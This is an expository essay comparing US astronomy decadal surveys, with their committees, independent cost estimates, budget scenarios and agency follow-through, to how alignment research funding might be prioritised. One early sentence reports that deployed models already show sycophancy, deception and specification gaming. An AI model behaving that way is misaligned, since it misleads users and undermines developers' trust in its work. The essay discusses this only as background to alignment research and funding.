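# Astronomy decadal surveys as a template for setting alignment funding priorities

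## What a decadal survey is and why it bears on alignment funding

A decadal survey is a study, done about once every ten years, in which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommend priorities for a scientific field to the government agencies that fund it. Astronomers started the practice in 1964 and published their seventh survey, Astro2020, in November 2021. The best-known part of each astronomy survey is a ranked list of telescopes and space missions, which NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Congress use to guide spending. Alignment, the research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, has no such list. Whether it should have one depends partly on why astronomers wanted theirs.

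### Why astronomers rank their own projects

The National Academies are a private, nonprofit institution that advises the nation on science and technology under a congressional charter Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. They build no telescopes and receive no money to run the projects they assess, which is one reason Rieke, in *Decadal Surveys*, calls them a logical choice to oversee the ranking. The main users of the ranking are NASA's Astrophysics Division, whose major missions include the Hubble, Chandra and Webb space telescopes, and NSF, which supports astronomy from the ground. NSF has turned the five divisions of its mathematical and physical sciences directorate into sections, according to Luo and Berkowitz in *A message from NSF MPS leadership on reorganization and merit review changes*, so the "astronomy division" that most writing on the subject refers to is now a section. The Department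 of Energy, which has an interest in particle astrophysics, helps pay for the surveys and also consults them.

Rieke, who led the work on project priorities for the 2010 survey, traces decadal surveys to the 1960s, when astronomers realised that their ambitions needed more federal money than the budget could supply, so somebody had to decide what to build. According to Scientific American's *This Report Could Make or Break the Next 30 Years*, NASA had teams prepare four large space telescopes for the Astro2020 committee to consider. Lynx would have studied black holes in x-rays and Origins the formation of galaxies in far-infrared light, while HabEx and LUVOIR would have looked for Earth-like planets around other stars. Estimated costs ranged from a little under $7 billion for Lynx to as much as $20 billion for the larger version of LUVOIR. No single instrument collects every kind of light,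 and the money available at any one time covers only a few such projects, perhaps only one.

A shortage means someone must choose, and Bahcall's *Prioritizing Science* gives the political reason for astronomers to do it themselves. If they do not set their own priorities, agency and congressional officials will do it for them, "and will do it less well". Bahcall chaired the survey for the 1990s, whose committee studied about ten times as many initiatives as it endorsed. Officials have found the astronomers' refusals useful. Joel Parriott spent ten years at the White House Office of Management and Budget, where he handled the surveys' recommendations. He told Scientific American that a low rank meant a project "didn't have the community's endorsement", which gave his office a ready answer to astronomers who lobbied for it.

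Bahcall's argument has two parts, and both must hold for it to apply to alignment. The first is that somebody will choose between projects whatever the researchers do, which is as true of alignment as of astronomy. The second is that researchers acting together would choose better than funders. This is less obvious in alignment because many funders employ the researchers, as discussed below.

Other fields have adopted the astronomers' template, although all of them depend heavily on federal agencies. The National Academies' *Space Science Decadal Surveys* now cover five disciplines, including planetary science and Earth observation. The Academies' *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), a review of progress halfway through the 2010 survey's decade, lists others in branches of physics, ocean science and civil aeronautics. A respected ranking does not guarantee funding, however. *Astronomy, Materials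 Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that with less than a month of the 2026 fiscal year left, NSF had made half as many astronomy grants as it averaged in 2021 to 2024.

### Alignment research and the people who pay for it

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, points to misalignment that deployed models already show, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task but missing its purpose). Researchers work on misalignment through different research agendas, which are lines of work that each have their own account of the problem and their own methods.

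Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations, hoping to detect a harmful aim that its answers would not reveal. Scalable oversight researchers test ways to help people judge AI work that will be too long or too difficult for them to check unaided, such as having one AI system criticise another's answer before a person rules on it. Agent foundations researchers, whose work is closer to mathematics and philosophy, study what it means for a system to have a goal and when that goal would survive changes the system makes to itself.

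It is tempting to say that such different things cannot go on one list. But astronomers put x-ray telescopes and planet-hunting telescopes on one list. The harder difficulty is that supporters of Lynx never had to deny that planets exist or that a large mirror would find them, whereas supporters of one alignment agenda may think that another addresses the wrong problem, or would fail on the systems that matter most. There is also no settled set of items to rank. A telescope proposal arrives with a name, a team and a design. The compilers of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), who tried to bring earlier overviews together, found that different researchers used "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes". (Several of the works discussed here deal with "AI safety" or "AI reliability and security", wider subjects of which alignment is a part.)

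AI developers, philanthropies and governments all fund alignment research. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ alignment researchers and pay them from company budgets. Philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences make grants to researchers elsewhere, usually through a funding call, a public invitation to apply that states which subjects the funder wants to support. In government, the UK's AI Security Institute publishes its own priorities in its *Research Agenda*, and NSF's computing directorate funds foundational work on making intelligent technologies operate safely and reliably. No single legislature sets all these funders' budgets, and none of them has to follow advice addressed to another.

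### Priorities, rankings and allocations

People who ask for "priorities" in alignment may want any of three things. The first is a list, which names the subjects that deserve support without ranking them. Schmidt Sciences' list of questions within the scope of its funding is one example, and the funder does not present it as exhaustive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a much broader example. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research.

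A ranking puts the items in order, so that a reader with too little money for everything knows what to drop. Bahcall recalls that the most hotly debated issue in the 1990s survey was whether to rank space and ground-based telescopes in a single list. In preliminary discussions, most agency staff opposed a combined ranking because they feared that trouble at one agency would hold up another agency's favourite project. The committee combined them anyway, and Bahcall later knew of no case of such a delay.

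The National Academies cannot allocate money, because only Congress and the agencies control it. Jason Tumlinson of the Space Telescope Science Institute described a survey to Scientific American as the start of a years-long negotiation between scientists, NASA, contractors, Congress and the White House.

In astronomy, a ranking comes fairly close to implying an allocation, because a large telescope is useless unless it is built in full. An agency that trusts the ranking can fund the top item and then see how much money is left. Most alignment research can be funded in smaller amounts. If a committee ranked interpretability above agent foundations, a philanthropist with $10 million would still not know whether to divide it nine to one or six to four, and could sensibly give the next grant to agent foundations if all the good interpretability applicants already had funding. A committee ranking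 alignment work would therefore have to state whether it was comparing the usefulness of whole agendas or of one more grant to each.

### A committee's consensus and an average of opinions

A decadal survey's ranking comes from a consensus report, whose text a chosen committee has agreed on. The definition that accompanies the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* describes such a report as formal advice on a set task from a knowledgeable and balanced committee. Bahcall's committee took straw ballots before settling its ranking, but it adopted the final order unanimously, after each member had proposed changes to a draft.

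In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) instead asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and for tractability, meaning how likely further work is to make progress. They multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a "promise score" of at most 25. These scores rank the areas without the specialists having to persuade one another.

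Averaging can hide disagreement. If half the respondents rate an agenda 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, because they think it vital but hopeless, and the other half rate it 1 and 5, because they think it easy but pointless, both means are 3 and the promise score is 3 × 3 = 9. Yet each respondent's own two ratings multiply to only 5. An agenda that everyone rated 3 and 3 would also score 9, although the whole field mildly approves of it and nobody favors the first. A committee that discussed the first agenda would probably discover this within minutes. Anyone who looked at the spread of the ratings as well as the means would notice it too. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* focuses mainly on spread, using polls that ask people how much credence they give to disputed claims to map where the field agrees and disagrees.

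Committees also have a weakness, because fifteen or twenty people stand in for thousands. The members of the Astro2020 committee worked under a promise of secrecy, and Scientific American reports that some astronomers call the survey "the voice of God". Bahcall thought that another committee of experts would have produced a list similar to his own committee's if its members had also spent a year comparing all the proposals, but he was judging a committee he had chaired, and there was no second committee to check his claim against. He argued more convincingly that having to persuade colleagues in other specialties, which a questionnaire doesn't require, improved the projects and widened their support.

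Astronomers insist that a decadal survey both reach a consensus and rank its priorities. The 2026 Singapore document sets out "points of broad consensus" but does not rank them. It went through several rounds of comment from the conference participants and its steering committee, which included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. O'Brien and colleagues provide a ranking, but not one reached by consensus.

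### Whether anyone has proposed a survey of alignment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run a decadal survey of alignment or published a proposal for one. In *How do you fix a field?*, Rubin suggests an astronomy-style survey as a remedy for the troubles of an academic field unrelated to AI, and says she does not see the idea "proposed much elsewhere". *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Science Prioritization for Astro2020* (2019), a paper submitted to the astronomy survey, recommends that the panels use machine learning to help identify promising science, after a trial to see whether the technique could have predicted the 2010 survey's priorities.

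Several efforts within AI have parts of what a survey would need. The Computing Community Consortium held three workshops and a town hall in 2019 to produce a 20-year roadmap meant to inform federal spending, but the roadmap covered AI research as a whole. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), an invitation to a two-day meeting in April 2026, gave the meeting's goal as identifying key issues and informing a research agenda. The meeting was on security, a subject close to alignment. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, describes talks by speakers from companies such as Microsoft and Meta, whereas a decadal survey has a committee with two years to compare proposals.

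Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has come closest to addressing the funder's question. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, it calls for repeated, fast scans of the field to find where the next dollar or full-time worker would most reduce risk. It commissioned one such scan from Michael Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas and identified 77 organisations. The scan has the same purpose as a decadal survey but almost none of the process, since one author did it quickly and someone is expected to repeat it soon. One of its key findings was that advocacy and communication, the work of getting governments and companies to adopt what researchers recommend, were neglected. A ranking of alignment research agendas would leave this work out, however much good the next dollar might do there.

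The comparison with astronomy therefore has no existing plan behind it, so the case has to be built from what each field does now. Alignment researchers could form a committee to rank their agendas for funders to follow. They could agree on which areas need support without ranking them, and let funders decide the order. Or they could make no common list and let each funder back what it judges best. The choice depends on how far alignment researchers agree, whether a ranking would stay useful while AI changes as fast as it does, and whether the field's money is organised so that a shared list would change where any of it goes.

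## How a decadal survey arrives at a ranked list

Astro2020 took nearly three years. In late 2018 the National Academies appointed two co-chairs, Fiona Harrison of Caltech and Robert Kennicutt of the University of Arizona and Texas A&M University, and the survey came out on 4 November 2021, about a year behind schedule. A committee of 20 and its panels reviewed almost 900 papers from astronomers, an outside contractor estimated the cost of the largest projects, and the committee fitted its choices to budget forecasts from NASA and NSF. The committee produced several short rankings, some with ties, and endorsed a number of other projects without ranking them.

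### What the sponsors asked for

NASA, NSF, the Department of Energy and an Air Force research office paid for the survey and set its limits. The National Academies' *Statement of Task, Additional Guidance, and Panel Descriptions* required the committee to identify the most compelling questions in astronomy and then rank the most important activities for the coming decade. For each activity, the committee had to weigh the scientific case, the timing, the likely cost, the readiness and risk of the technology, and what other countries and private donors were already doing. The sponsors also wanted decision rules, which are advance instructions for what an agency should do if funding, costs or technology differ from the plan.

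The committee could not reconsider projects already under construction, such as the Webb telescope. It could suggest changes to three missions that the 2010 survey had ranked highly and that had not yet flown, but it did not have to rank them against new proposals. These exclusions protect projects that earlier surveys chose. A large telescope can take 20 years to build, and few agencies or foreign partners would risk starting one if it had to compete again every ten years.

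### Who does the choosing

The National Academies received more than 450 nominations for the steering committee, SpaceNews reported in June 2019. Under the usual procedure, Academies staff consult senior astronomers and nominate a chair, who then works with the staff to propose the other members. For Astro2020 they looked for people with broad interests and avoided advocates of a single mission or subfield. They also wanted two or three members with the technical experience to judge whether a proposed spacecraft was realistic, such as Wanda Sigur, a former Lockheed Martin executive.

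The National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), the final edition of the survey, describes 13 panels with 127 members under the steering committee. Six science panels covered subjects such as galaxies, cosmology and planets around other stars. Six program panels mostly covered types of project, such as ground-based radio telescopes, and the thirteenth panel studied the profession, including its demographics and working climate. Every panel had a liaison from the steering committee, who joined the discussion but had no formal vote.

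Astronomers who were not on a panel could submit white papers, which are short cases for a question or a project. They sent 572 on science in early 2019 and 294 on projects and the state of the profession after a second call that July. Each paper was read by at least one panel.

The science panels went first. During the second half of 2019 each chose four questions for the decade and one area with great promise for discovery, making 24 questions and six areas. The committee had told them not to link their questions to particular telescopes. The program panels, which began meeting in November 2019, judged which projects could answer the questions and delivered their first written reports in June 2020. This order makes it harder for a telescope's supporters to write the questions around their instrument, although everyone on the science panels must have known roughly which telescopes were candidates.

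The committee asked the program panels to name the strongest projects but did not require a ranking. More than a hundred specialists on the panels narrowed the field, and the committee's 20 members ranked the projects that remained. The committee had planned six in-person meetings of three or four days each. The pandemic stopped these after two, and the committee replaced the rest with more than 20 all-day video meetings.

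Bahcall's survey had 15 panels with 300 members in total, and he organised most of the panels by observing technique, such as radio or infrared. He conceded that organising them by scientific goal would have been more logical, but people who share a technique tend to see things alike, and he was convinced that this made agreement easier. Astro2020 used two sets of panels, which kept some of that advantage while still settling the scientific questions first.

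### Independent cost evaluation

Teams that propose a telescope also estimate its price, and they have an incentive to be optimistic. In 2008 Congress told NASA that its agreements for decadal surveys must include independent estimates of cost and technical readiness whenever possible. The National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010), the survey before Astro2020, therefore set up a process called CATE and hired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit contractor, to run it. In *TRACE*, Persinger (2019) counts 17 concepts assessed for that survey, eight in space and nine on the ground. Astro2020 used an improved version of the process, called TRACE.

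A TRACE evaluation starts when a program panel picks the projects that interest it most and asks their teams for detailed information. The contractor compares the parts of each design with similar parts of past projects and runs several cost models. It adds allowances for problems that early plans tend to omit, such as a spacecraft that grows heavier and needs a bigger rocket, or a factory that takes longer than expected to learn to make a new component. Then it simulates the project many times with different combinations of these problems to produce a curve showing how likely the project is to stay within any given cost.

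The contractor takes the cost at the 70 percent point on that curve. If 70 out of 100 simulated versions of a telescope cost $5 billion or less, the estimate would be $5 billion. The contractor treats every project the same way, however detailed its design, so a cautious team does not lose to an optimistic one merely because it quoted a higher price.

The National Academies describe the results of the cost evaluation as only broad guidance on likely cost and schedule. The method works best for space missions, because the company has a large database of earlier ones. Ground observatories are more often one of a kind, and their evaluations left out operating costs and the risk that funding would fall through. The program panels had to assess both themselves, sometimes with help from unpaid consultants.

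An alignment committee would have no comparable record of finished projects to estimate from. For most alignment agendas, it would also have to estimate whether the work will succeed, rather than the price of a year's work, which is easy to state. Telescope estimates are mainly about price and completion date, because scientists are fairly confident that the finished instrument will see what they designed it to see.

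### Budget scenarios

Once a committee has a cost estimate for each project, it needs to know how much money will be available. In the most optimistic forecast NASA gave Astro2020, the astrophysics budget grew by about 2 percent a year, from $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $2.5 billion in 2040. The committee assumed inflation of 2.7 percent a year, so even this budget would buy roughly a tenth less in 2040 than in 2025. About $1 billion of the budget was for programs NASA already ran, and new projects had to fit within the rest.

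The committee used the optimistic budget forecast because the agencies had urged it to be ambitious. According to the National Academies, the committee's program for NASA would cost about $23.5 billion through 2043, only $0.15 billion less than the forecast total. Spending would exceed the annual forecast from 2035 to 2043, and the committee trusted NASA to work around the peak. Because the margin was less than 1 percent on a forecast covering more than 20 years, the plan needed instructions for what to do if the money fell short.

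Some recommendations also depended on budget calculations that a scientific ranking could not replace. The committee wanted a new line of mid-priced space missions, called probes, and had to choose a price cap. A NASA review had found that only one of nine probe concepts was likely to be affordable at $1 billion. NASA could not launch even one $2 billion probe a decade without cutting something else. The committee settled on a cap of $1.5 billion and a launch about every ten years.

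### What competes with what

Projects in Astro2020 compete only with others of roughly the same kind at the same agency. The committee kept space and ground projects separate, which largely means NASA and NSF, and so did not repeat the combined ranking that Bahcall had fought for. It divided each set into three groups. "Frontier" projects are the large telescopes, costing more than $1.5 billion in space or about $135 million on the ground. "Enabling" programs prepare the technology for later telescopes, and "sustaining" programs pay for smaller missions and instruments. The committee did not rank these groups against one another. Earlier surveys sorted projects into large, medium and small, and did not rank across those classes either.

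The committee also ranked projects within some groups. Among NASA's sustaining programs, it put small missions to study exploding and fast-changing objects ahead of the probes, because observatories already built or under way would soon be finding such objects and astronomers needed a way to follow them up. Among NSF's large projects, it ranked the Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope first, treating the two giant ground telescopes as one program. CMB-S4, a set of telescopes to study the oldest light in the universe, tied for second with design work for a new radio array. The committee put the giant telescopes first partly for their scientific reach and partly because their designs were mature and they needed money urgently. A project can therefore rank higher because it is ready or because it will collapse without help soon.

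Other projects have no rank. The committee endorsed IceCube-Gen2, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, but left it off the ranked list because NSF's physics division would pay for it. NSF had said that ranking physics projects against astronomy projects would not help, since the two divisions had different advisers and funding mechanisms. The companies, foundations and governments that fund alignment are much less closely connected than these two divisions, which were part of the same NSF directorate.

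Small projects are the other large exception. Bahcall's committee gave examples of good ones but left the choice to the agencies, which could use ordinary peer review to respond quickly to new developments. Krafton and Parriott similarly explain in *Some Food for Thought as We Await Release of the Astro2020 Report* that agencies usually invite proposals and ask a review panel to judge them, but turn to a decadal survey for facilities so expensive and slow to build that one panel's opinion is not enough. By that standard, a survey would leave most alignment grants unranked.

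All of these new projects also rank below older ones, because the committee's top priority for both agencies, among medium and large projects, was to finish those they had already begun.

Decision rules then tell the agency how to adapt the ranking. For the two giant ground telescopes, the committee asked NSF to hold an outside review by 2023. Each project had to show firm commitments from its partners for construction and running costs, and the Thirty Meter Telescope also had to settle on a site, since some Native Hawaiians opposed the preferred one on Maunakea. If both projects passed, NSF should aim for at least a quarter of the observing time on each. If only one passed, NSF should back that one alone and could take up to half of its observing time. If both passed but NSF could afford only one, it should consider which would better complement the even larger telescope that Europe was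 building in Chile. Rules like these let an agency respond to setbacks without convening a new committee, but they cover only the setbacks that the original committee anticipated.

### How the ultraviolet, optical and infrared telescope emerged

The largest choice in Astro2020 was among four flagship concepts that NASA had commissioned: Lynx, Origins, HabEx and LUVOIR. A team spent several years on the scientific case and design for each. NASA then had a separate group assess the costs, and two program panels studied the concepts. The Aerospace Corporation evaluated five designs, because HabEx and LUVOIR each came in more than one version. The estimates below are in billions of 2020 dollars.

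| Design | Light it would collect | NASA assessment group | TRACE estimate | Shortest development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUVOIR-B | ultraviolet to infrared | 8–10 | 17 | 20 years |
| HabEx 4-H | ultraviolet to infrared | 8–10 | 10.5 | 14 years |
| HabEx 3.2S | ultraviolet to infrared | – | 7.8 | 14 years |
| Lynx | x-ray | 6–8 | 9 | 18.5 years |
| Origins | far infrared | 6–8 | 10.6 | 15.5 years |

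LUVOIR-B, the smaller version of LUVOIR, shows how much the independent evaluation, TRACE, mattered. NASA's group had put LUVOIR-B in the same price range as the larger HabEx, but TRACE put its cost $6.5 billion higher. A committee with only the NASA group's figures might well have chosen LUVOIR-B because it was the more powerful telescope.

The development times in the last column affected the outcome even more. NASA could not afford to build two such telescopes at once, and the times for one version of each concept add up to 68 years. That total assumes that each project starts immediately and gets its ideal budget every year, which rarely happens. Harrison put the real figure at 80 to 100 years in Physics Today's *Astro2020 proposes new approaches to realizing projects* (2021), and gave this as the reason the committee "didn't rank the mission proposals 1, 2, 3, 4." Martin Elvis, who served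 on one of the program panels, told the magazine that second place had normally meant nothing, because the winner's cost crowded out the runner-up.

The committee changed the items on the list. It put a telescope that could look for signs of life on Earth-like planets first, then considered how big the telescope had to be. The program panel had found that an 8-metre telescope on the scale of LUVOIR-B would probably not launch before the late 2040s or early 2050s, and that the 4-metre HabEx might examine too few planets and would not do enough for the rest of astronomy to justify its price. The committee chose a mirror of about 6 metres, which could launch in the first half of the 2040s. It should be able to study the atmospheres of about 25 potentially habitable planets, enough to give a meaningful result even if such planets are rarer than astronomers expect. SpaceNews described the telescope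 as a hybrid of HabEx and LUVOIR.

The estimated price of the hybrid is $11 billion, including five years of operation. This figure is less certain than those in the table because the contractor had no 6-metre design to evaluate. The committee instead took the spending pattern from the TRACE analysis of LUVOIR-B and scaled the total to match the cost of the Webb telescope, whose 6.5-metre mirror is about the same size. The committee thought the comparison conservative because Webb had suffered from poor management and uneven funding, and because it has to operate at very low temperatures, while the new telescope could be tested at room temperature. But the new telescope has to block out the light of a star ten billion times brighter than the planet beside it. Laboratory tests had shown that this was feasible, and NASA's Roman Space Telescope, then in development, would test several of the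 key techniques, though not at the level the new telescope needed.

For that reason the committee recommended that NASA spend about six years and $800 million developing the technology and settling the design before it started building. An independent review would then decide whether construction could begin late in the decade, and would reconsider whether to accept a smaller telescope in order to launch earlier. The x-ray and far-infrared telescopes would enter the same preparatory program about five years after the first, with equal priority. Each had a target cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, about half or less of what TRACE had estimated for Lynx and Origins. If NASA could afford to start only one of them, a review halfway through the decade should advise which. Work on both should go ahead even if the first telescope ran late.

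The committee merged two of the four telescope concepts and shrank the other two before ranking them. It could do this because engineers can calculate how a telescope's cost, size and scientific return are related. An alignment committee could not merge interpretability and agent foundations into an intermediate research program in this way.

### How a committee reaches agreement

Bahcall's account of the 1990s survey is the fullest description by a participant of how 20 people with different specialties agree on one ranking. He became chair in February 1989 and spent most of the next three months asking hundreds of astronomers which colleagues' judgment they trusted. Thirteen of his first 15 choices agreed to serve. He believed that astronomers' respect for these people was the committee's most important asset, and that he could have found others equally well qualified but none more respected.

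The committee held three nonbinding ballots over several months. These showed which projects had real support, so members could spend their time on those. Before the final decision, the panel chairs argued for their projects and helped compare them. The 15 committee members then decided the order among themselves.

The committee met in Irvine, California, in July 1990 to settle the ranking. Members had agreed that if they failed, they would meet again a month later in Washington, chosen as the least pleasant place they could think of in midsummer. On the evening before the vote, Bahcall, the chair, wrote out a draft ranking by hand. Several members had suggested this so that nobody would come away as a winner or a loser. The next day each member in turn proposed any changes they wanted, beginning with the types of equipment on which they agreed most. By the time everyone had spoken, the order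 was clear. The procedure must have given Bahcall a good deal of influence, since the others were amending his list, but he had three ballots to guide him when he wrote it.

Veterans of similar committees had warned Bahcall to expect tense bargaining, with members trading support for one another's projects. "This never happened," he writes, and he credits a decision to judge scientific merit alone and ignore political appeal. His best evidence is that the top-ranked medium-sized project, adaptive optics, which removes atmospheric blur from telescope images, was by far the cheapest in its category. Members who were trading favours would more likely have pushed expensive projects to the top. Almost nobody in the audiences Bahcall showed the list to noticed this except George Kennan, the former ambassador to the Soviet Union, who said he could not remember another case of a government's advisers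 putting the least expensive recommendation first. Still, one item cannot rule out trades lower on the list, and Bahcall was describing his own committee.

The ranking also needs support from astronomers outside the committee, but no rule obliges those whose projects ranked low to give it. Krafton and Parriott, giving the view of the American Astronomical Society's policy staff, argue that supporting it is in their own interest. An astronomer who tells a politician that a rival telescope is too expensive or too risky supplies an argument that works equally well against their own. Cancelling a flagship also doesn't free money for the next project in line, because Congress doesn't provide it. They add that a low-ranked project is delayed rather than rejected, if the agencies have enough money to reach it. Elvis's remark about second place suggests that they often don't.

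### Open ideas and closed choices

US particle physicists gather ideas and rank them in separate stages. About once a decade the American Physical Society's particle physics division runs an open study called Snowmass, where anyone in the field can argue for an idea. The 2022 meeting drew about 1,200 people and 511 white papers, according to Physics Today's *US particle physicists envision future of the field* (2022). The ranking was left to the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, a group of about 30, which *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022) notes is free to depart from what Snowmass recommends. The Department of Energy and NSF gave P5 its instructions in November 2022, including two tight budget scenarios. By P5's own record, it held six town halls between February and June 2023, while a separate group examined costs, and began its closed sessions at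 the end of May. Its parent committee approved the result on 8 December 2023. P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024) explains that the panel ranked large and medium projects by scientific merit and then by maturity of design. It also describes what the country would lose under the lower budget, including a major dark matter experiment that would go to another host. *US National Input to the European Strategy Update for Particle Physics* (2025) calls this "a true prioritization" because P5 kept only what reasonable funding could support. Astro2020 had an easier task because it worked from a single, optimistic budget forecast.

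In both fields the committees do their ranking in private, and a sceptic can object that this is where bargaining would take place. Mark Sykes, then head of the Planetary Science Institute, told a House hearing in 2019 that he would let the public comment on drafts before the committee made them final. An exemption in federal law lets the National Academies hold closed meetings, and Krafton and Parriott say that members use them to digest the evidence and work through their disagreements.

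The Academies come closest to a reply when they explain outside review. Before publication, independent experts read the draft and send criticisms, and two other scientists check that the committee has considered each one. The comments and the draft stay confidential "to protect the integrity of the deliberative process." Bahcall answered 18 referees point by point and found it painful, but none of them asked him to change the order of the priorities. The referees of Astro2020 did not see the final draft or have to endorse its conclusions. Review tests whether the committee's arguments are coherent, but it cannot show whether members reached their positions through those arguments or through a deal.

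Publishing the panel reports does more to answer Sykes, because readers of Astro2020 can compare what each panel advised with what the committee decided. The committee sometimes says that it disagrees. One program panel wanted the future far-infrared and x-ray telescopes to focus on how black holes and galaxies evolve together, and the committee wrote that this was not necessarily the right focus. But readers cannot check the reasoning behind the overall mix of projects. The committee made "balance" a governing principle, and its program includes something for planet hunters, x-ray astronomers, radio astronomers and cosmologists. Either good scientific judgment or a deal to give every specialty a share could produce such a program.

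Astronomers have mostly accepted this uncertainty, partly because of strict conflict-of-interest rules and a committee chosen to exclude advocates. The same rules would be harder to apply to an alignment committee, because many of the people best qualified to sit on it work for AI developers with their own favoured agendas. If they ranked those agendas in a closed meeting, they would need to justify the process better than the Academies have had to.

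## How far NASA, NSF and Congress follow the list

*An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys* (Pan and Trimble, 2023) counts roughly a third of the recommended projects as operating within 15 years on mostly federal money. Another third came later or relied on other backers, and the last third never happened. By law, NASA has to commission decadal surveys and take them into account, but neither NASA nor NSF has to carry out an astronomy survey's recommendations, and Congress can fund whatever it chooses.

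### From report to money

After a survey comes out, NASA and NSF study it and decide which parts they can afford. Each agency then negotiates its budget with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the President sends Congress one request for the whole government. The House and Senate appropriations committees write their own spending bills, which may give a telescope more or less than the President requested, or nothing. One of these bills covers both NASA and NSF. Once it becomes law, the agencies divide the money among their programs, within any limits Congress has set.

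Congress sets budgets every year, so a telescope that takes ten years to build needs money from about ten budgets. In any of those years, the agency may leave it out of its plans, OMB may cut it from the budget request, or Congress may refuse to fund it. An agency can also accept a recommendation in principle and then spend little on it, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

### What the law requires and what is only custom

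The U.S. Code's *National Academies Decadal Surveys* section requires NASA to periodically commission surveys that recommend priorities for the next decade. The survey committees must also name events, such as large cost growth or a major scientific advance, that would justify re-examining those priorities. A separate one-sentence provision of the Code, *Decadal results* (2010), requires NASA to "take into account the current decadal surveys" when submitting the President's budget request to Congress. Under that wording, an administrator could probably read a survey carefully, reject most of its recommendations and still comply with the law.

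Congress used firmer language for Earth science in the same 2010 act. In the U.S. Code, *Decadal Survey missions implementation for Earth observation* (2010) requires NASA to "undertake to implement, as appropriate," the missions in the Earth science survey, within the funds authorised. "As appropriate" gives NASA wide discretion, but the agency must still try to implement the missions. Congress did not impose the same duty for astronomy. All three provisions apply to NASA, not NSF, so NSF follows astronomy surveys only by custom.

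The custom of following the surveys is fairly strong. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies* page, agencies usually follow a survey's priorities strictly, "budgets permitting". The National Academies' *Foundations of a Healthy and Vital Research Community for NASA Science* (2022) quotes an older description of a survey as both "sword and shield", because scientists use it to win new projects and to defend existing ones from cuts. NASA's 2025–2026 science plan lists implementing survey recommendations as one measure of success, though "in concert with national priorities and needs". These qualifications matter a great deal, because budgets often fall short and a new administration can redefine national priorities in its first few months.

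### The overall record

Pan and Trimble traced the requests in the first six astronomy surveys. They left out Astro2020 because it was too recent to score. Trimble had taken part in the process she was assessing, as chair of a panel for the 1990s survey. The table below combines three of their five categories into one column: projects that came late, projects funded mostly by state, private or foreign money, and projects that fit both descriptions.

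| Survey for the | Requests | Operating within 15 years, mostly federal money | Late, or mostly other money | Never, or very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 13 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1970s | 21 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1980s | 21 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1990s | 29 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 2000s | 23 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 2010s | 23 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 130 | 46 | 44 | 40 |

The totals here are sums of the rows, and some differ by one or two from those Pan and Trimble print. The 46 successes include three projects that were only similar to what the committee had requested.

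The scoring is generous in places. Among the requests from the 2000s survey, Pan and Trimble count the LISA gravitational-wave observatory as "eventually built" because of a small test spacecraft. They also count the Athena x-ray telescope, which has a possible launch date of 2035. They give partial credit for a giant ground telescope because of an instrument that opened in 1998, before the survey came out. The number of requests is also a matter of judgment, since their scorecard shows 23 for the 2010 survey but their detailed list has 15. None of this changes the picture of rough thirds much, but the figures are approximate.

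Pan and Trimble think astronomers would no longer want many of the telescopes in the last column, which never appeared, because better ideas have replaced them. Some projects in the middle columns fell short of what was requested. The 1960s committee asked for three large optical telescopes and got two, at the bottom of the size range it had suggested. The 1970s committee asked for four orbiting high-energy observatories and got three.

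The projects at the top of each list have done much better than the rest. The highest priorities of the first six surveys include the Very Large Array of radio telescopes, the Chandra x-ray observatory, the Spitzer infrared telescope and Webb, all of which astronomers have used heavily. However, Pan and Trimble find that projects once took under ten years from request to completion and now take much longer.

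Bahcall gave his own survey a far better score. Writing in about 1997, six years after its publication, he reviewed 17 named projects and counted 15 of them, or 88 percent, as successes. The two exceptions were a solar telescope and an extension of the Very Large Array. Pan and Trimble's figure for the same survey is 11 out of 29, or 38 percent, if a project has to be operating within 15 years on mostly federal money. It rises to 76 percent if late projects and privately or foreign-funded ones count too.

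Much of the gap comes from the definition of success. Bahcall counted a project as a success if an agency had begun or was developing it. One such project, an array of millimetre-wave telescopes, produced its first science in 2011 as ALMA, 20 years after the survey. Another, a spacecraft for measuring star positions very precisely, never flew. Bahcall's measure is too lenient for judging whether a survey delivers telescopes, but arguably better for judging whether agencies accept its advice. An agency that starts a project has accepted the advice, even if technical problems or later budgets stop the project.

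No comparable official verdict on Astro2020 exists yet. The National Academies were still working on their midterm assessment in September 2026.

### The Webb telescope

The survey for the 2000s ranked the Next Generation Space Telescope, later renamed Webb, first and estimated its cost at about $1 billion. In July 2011, a House subcommittee voted to cancel it. Congress kept it going but capped development spending, and NASA later exceeded the cap. Webb launched on 25 December 2021 with a smaller mirror than astronomers had first wanted, and by then its cost had risen to about $10 billion.

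The overrun took money from other highly ranked projects. *The Next U.S. Astronomy Decadal Survey* (Burrows, 2017) describes "severe belt tightening" in NASA's Astrophysics Division that compromised the 2010 survey's program. NASA left Europe to carry out x-ray and gravitational-wave missions that the survey had ranked highly, and their scope shrank. NASA also scaled back the recommended expansion of its Explorer program, a series of smaller missions that launch more often.

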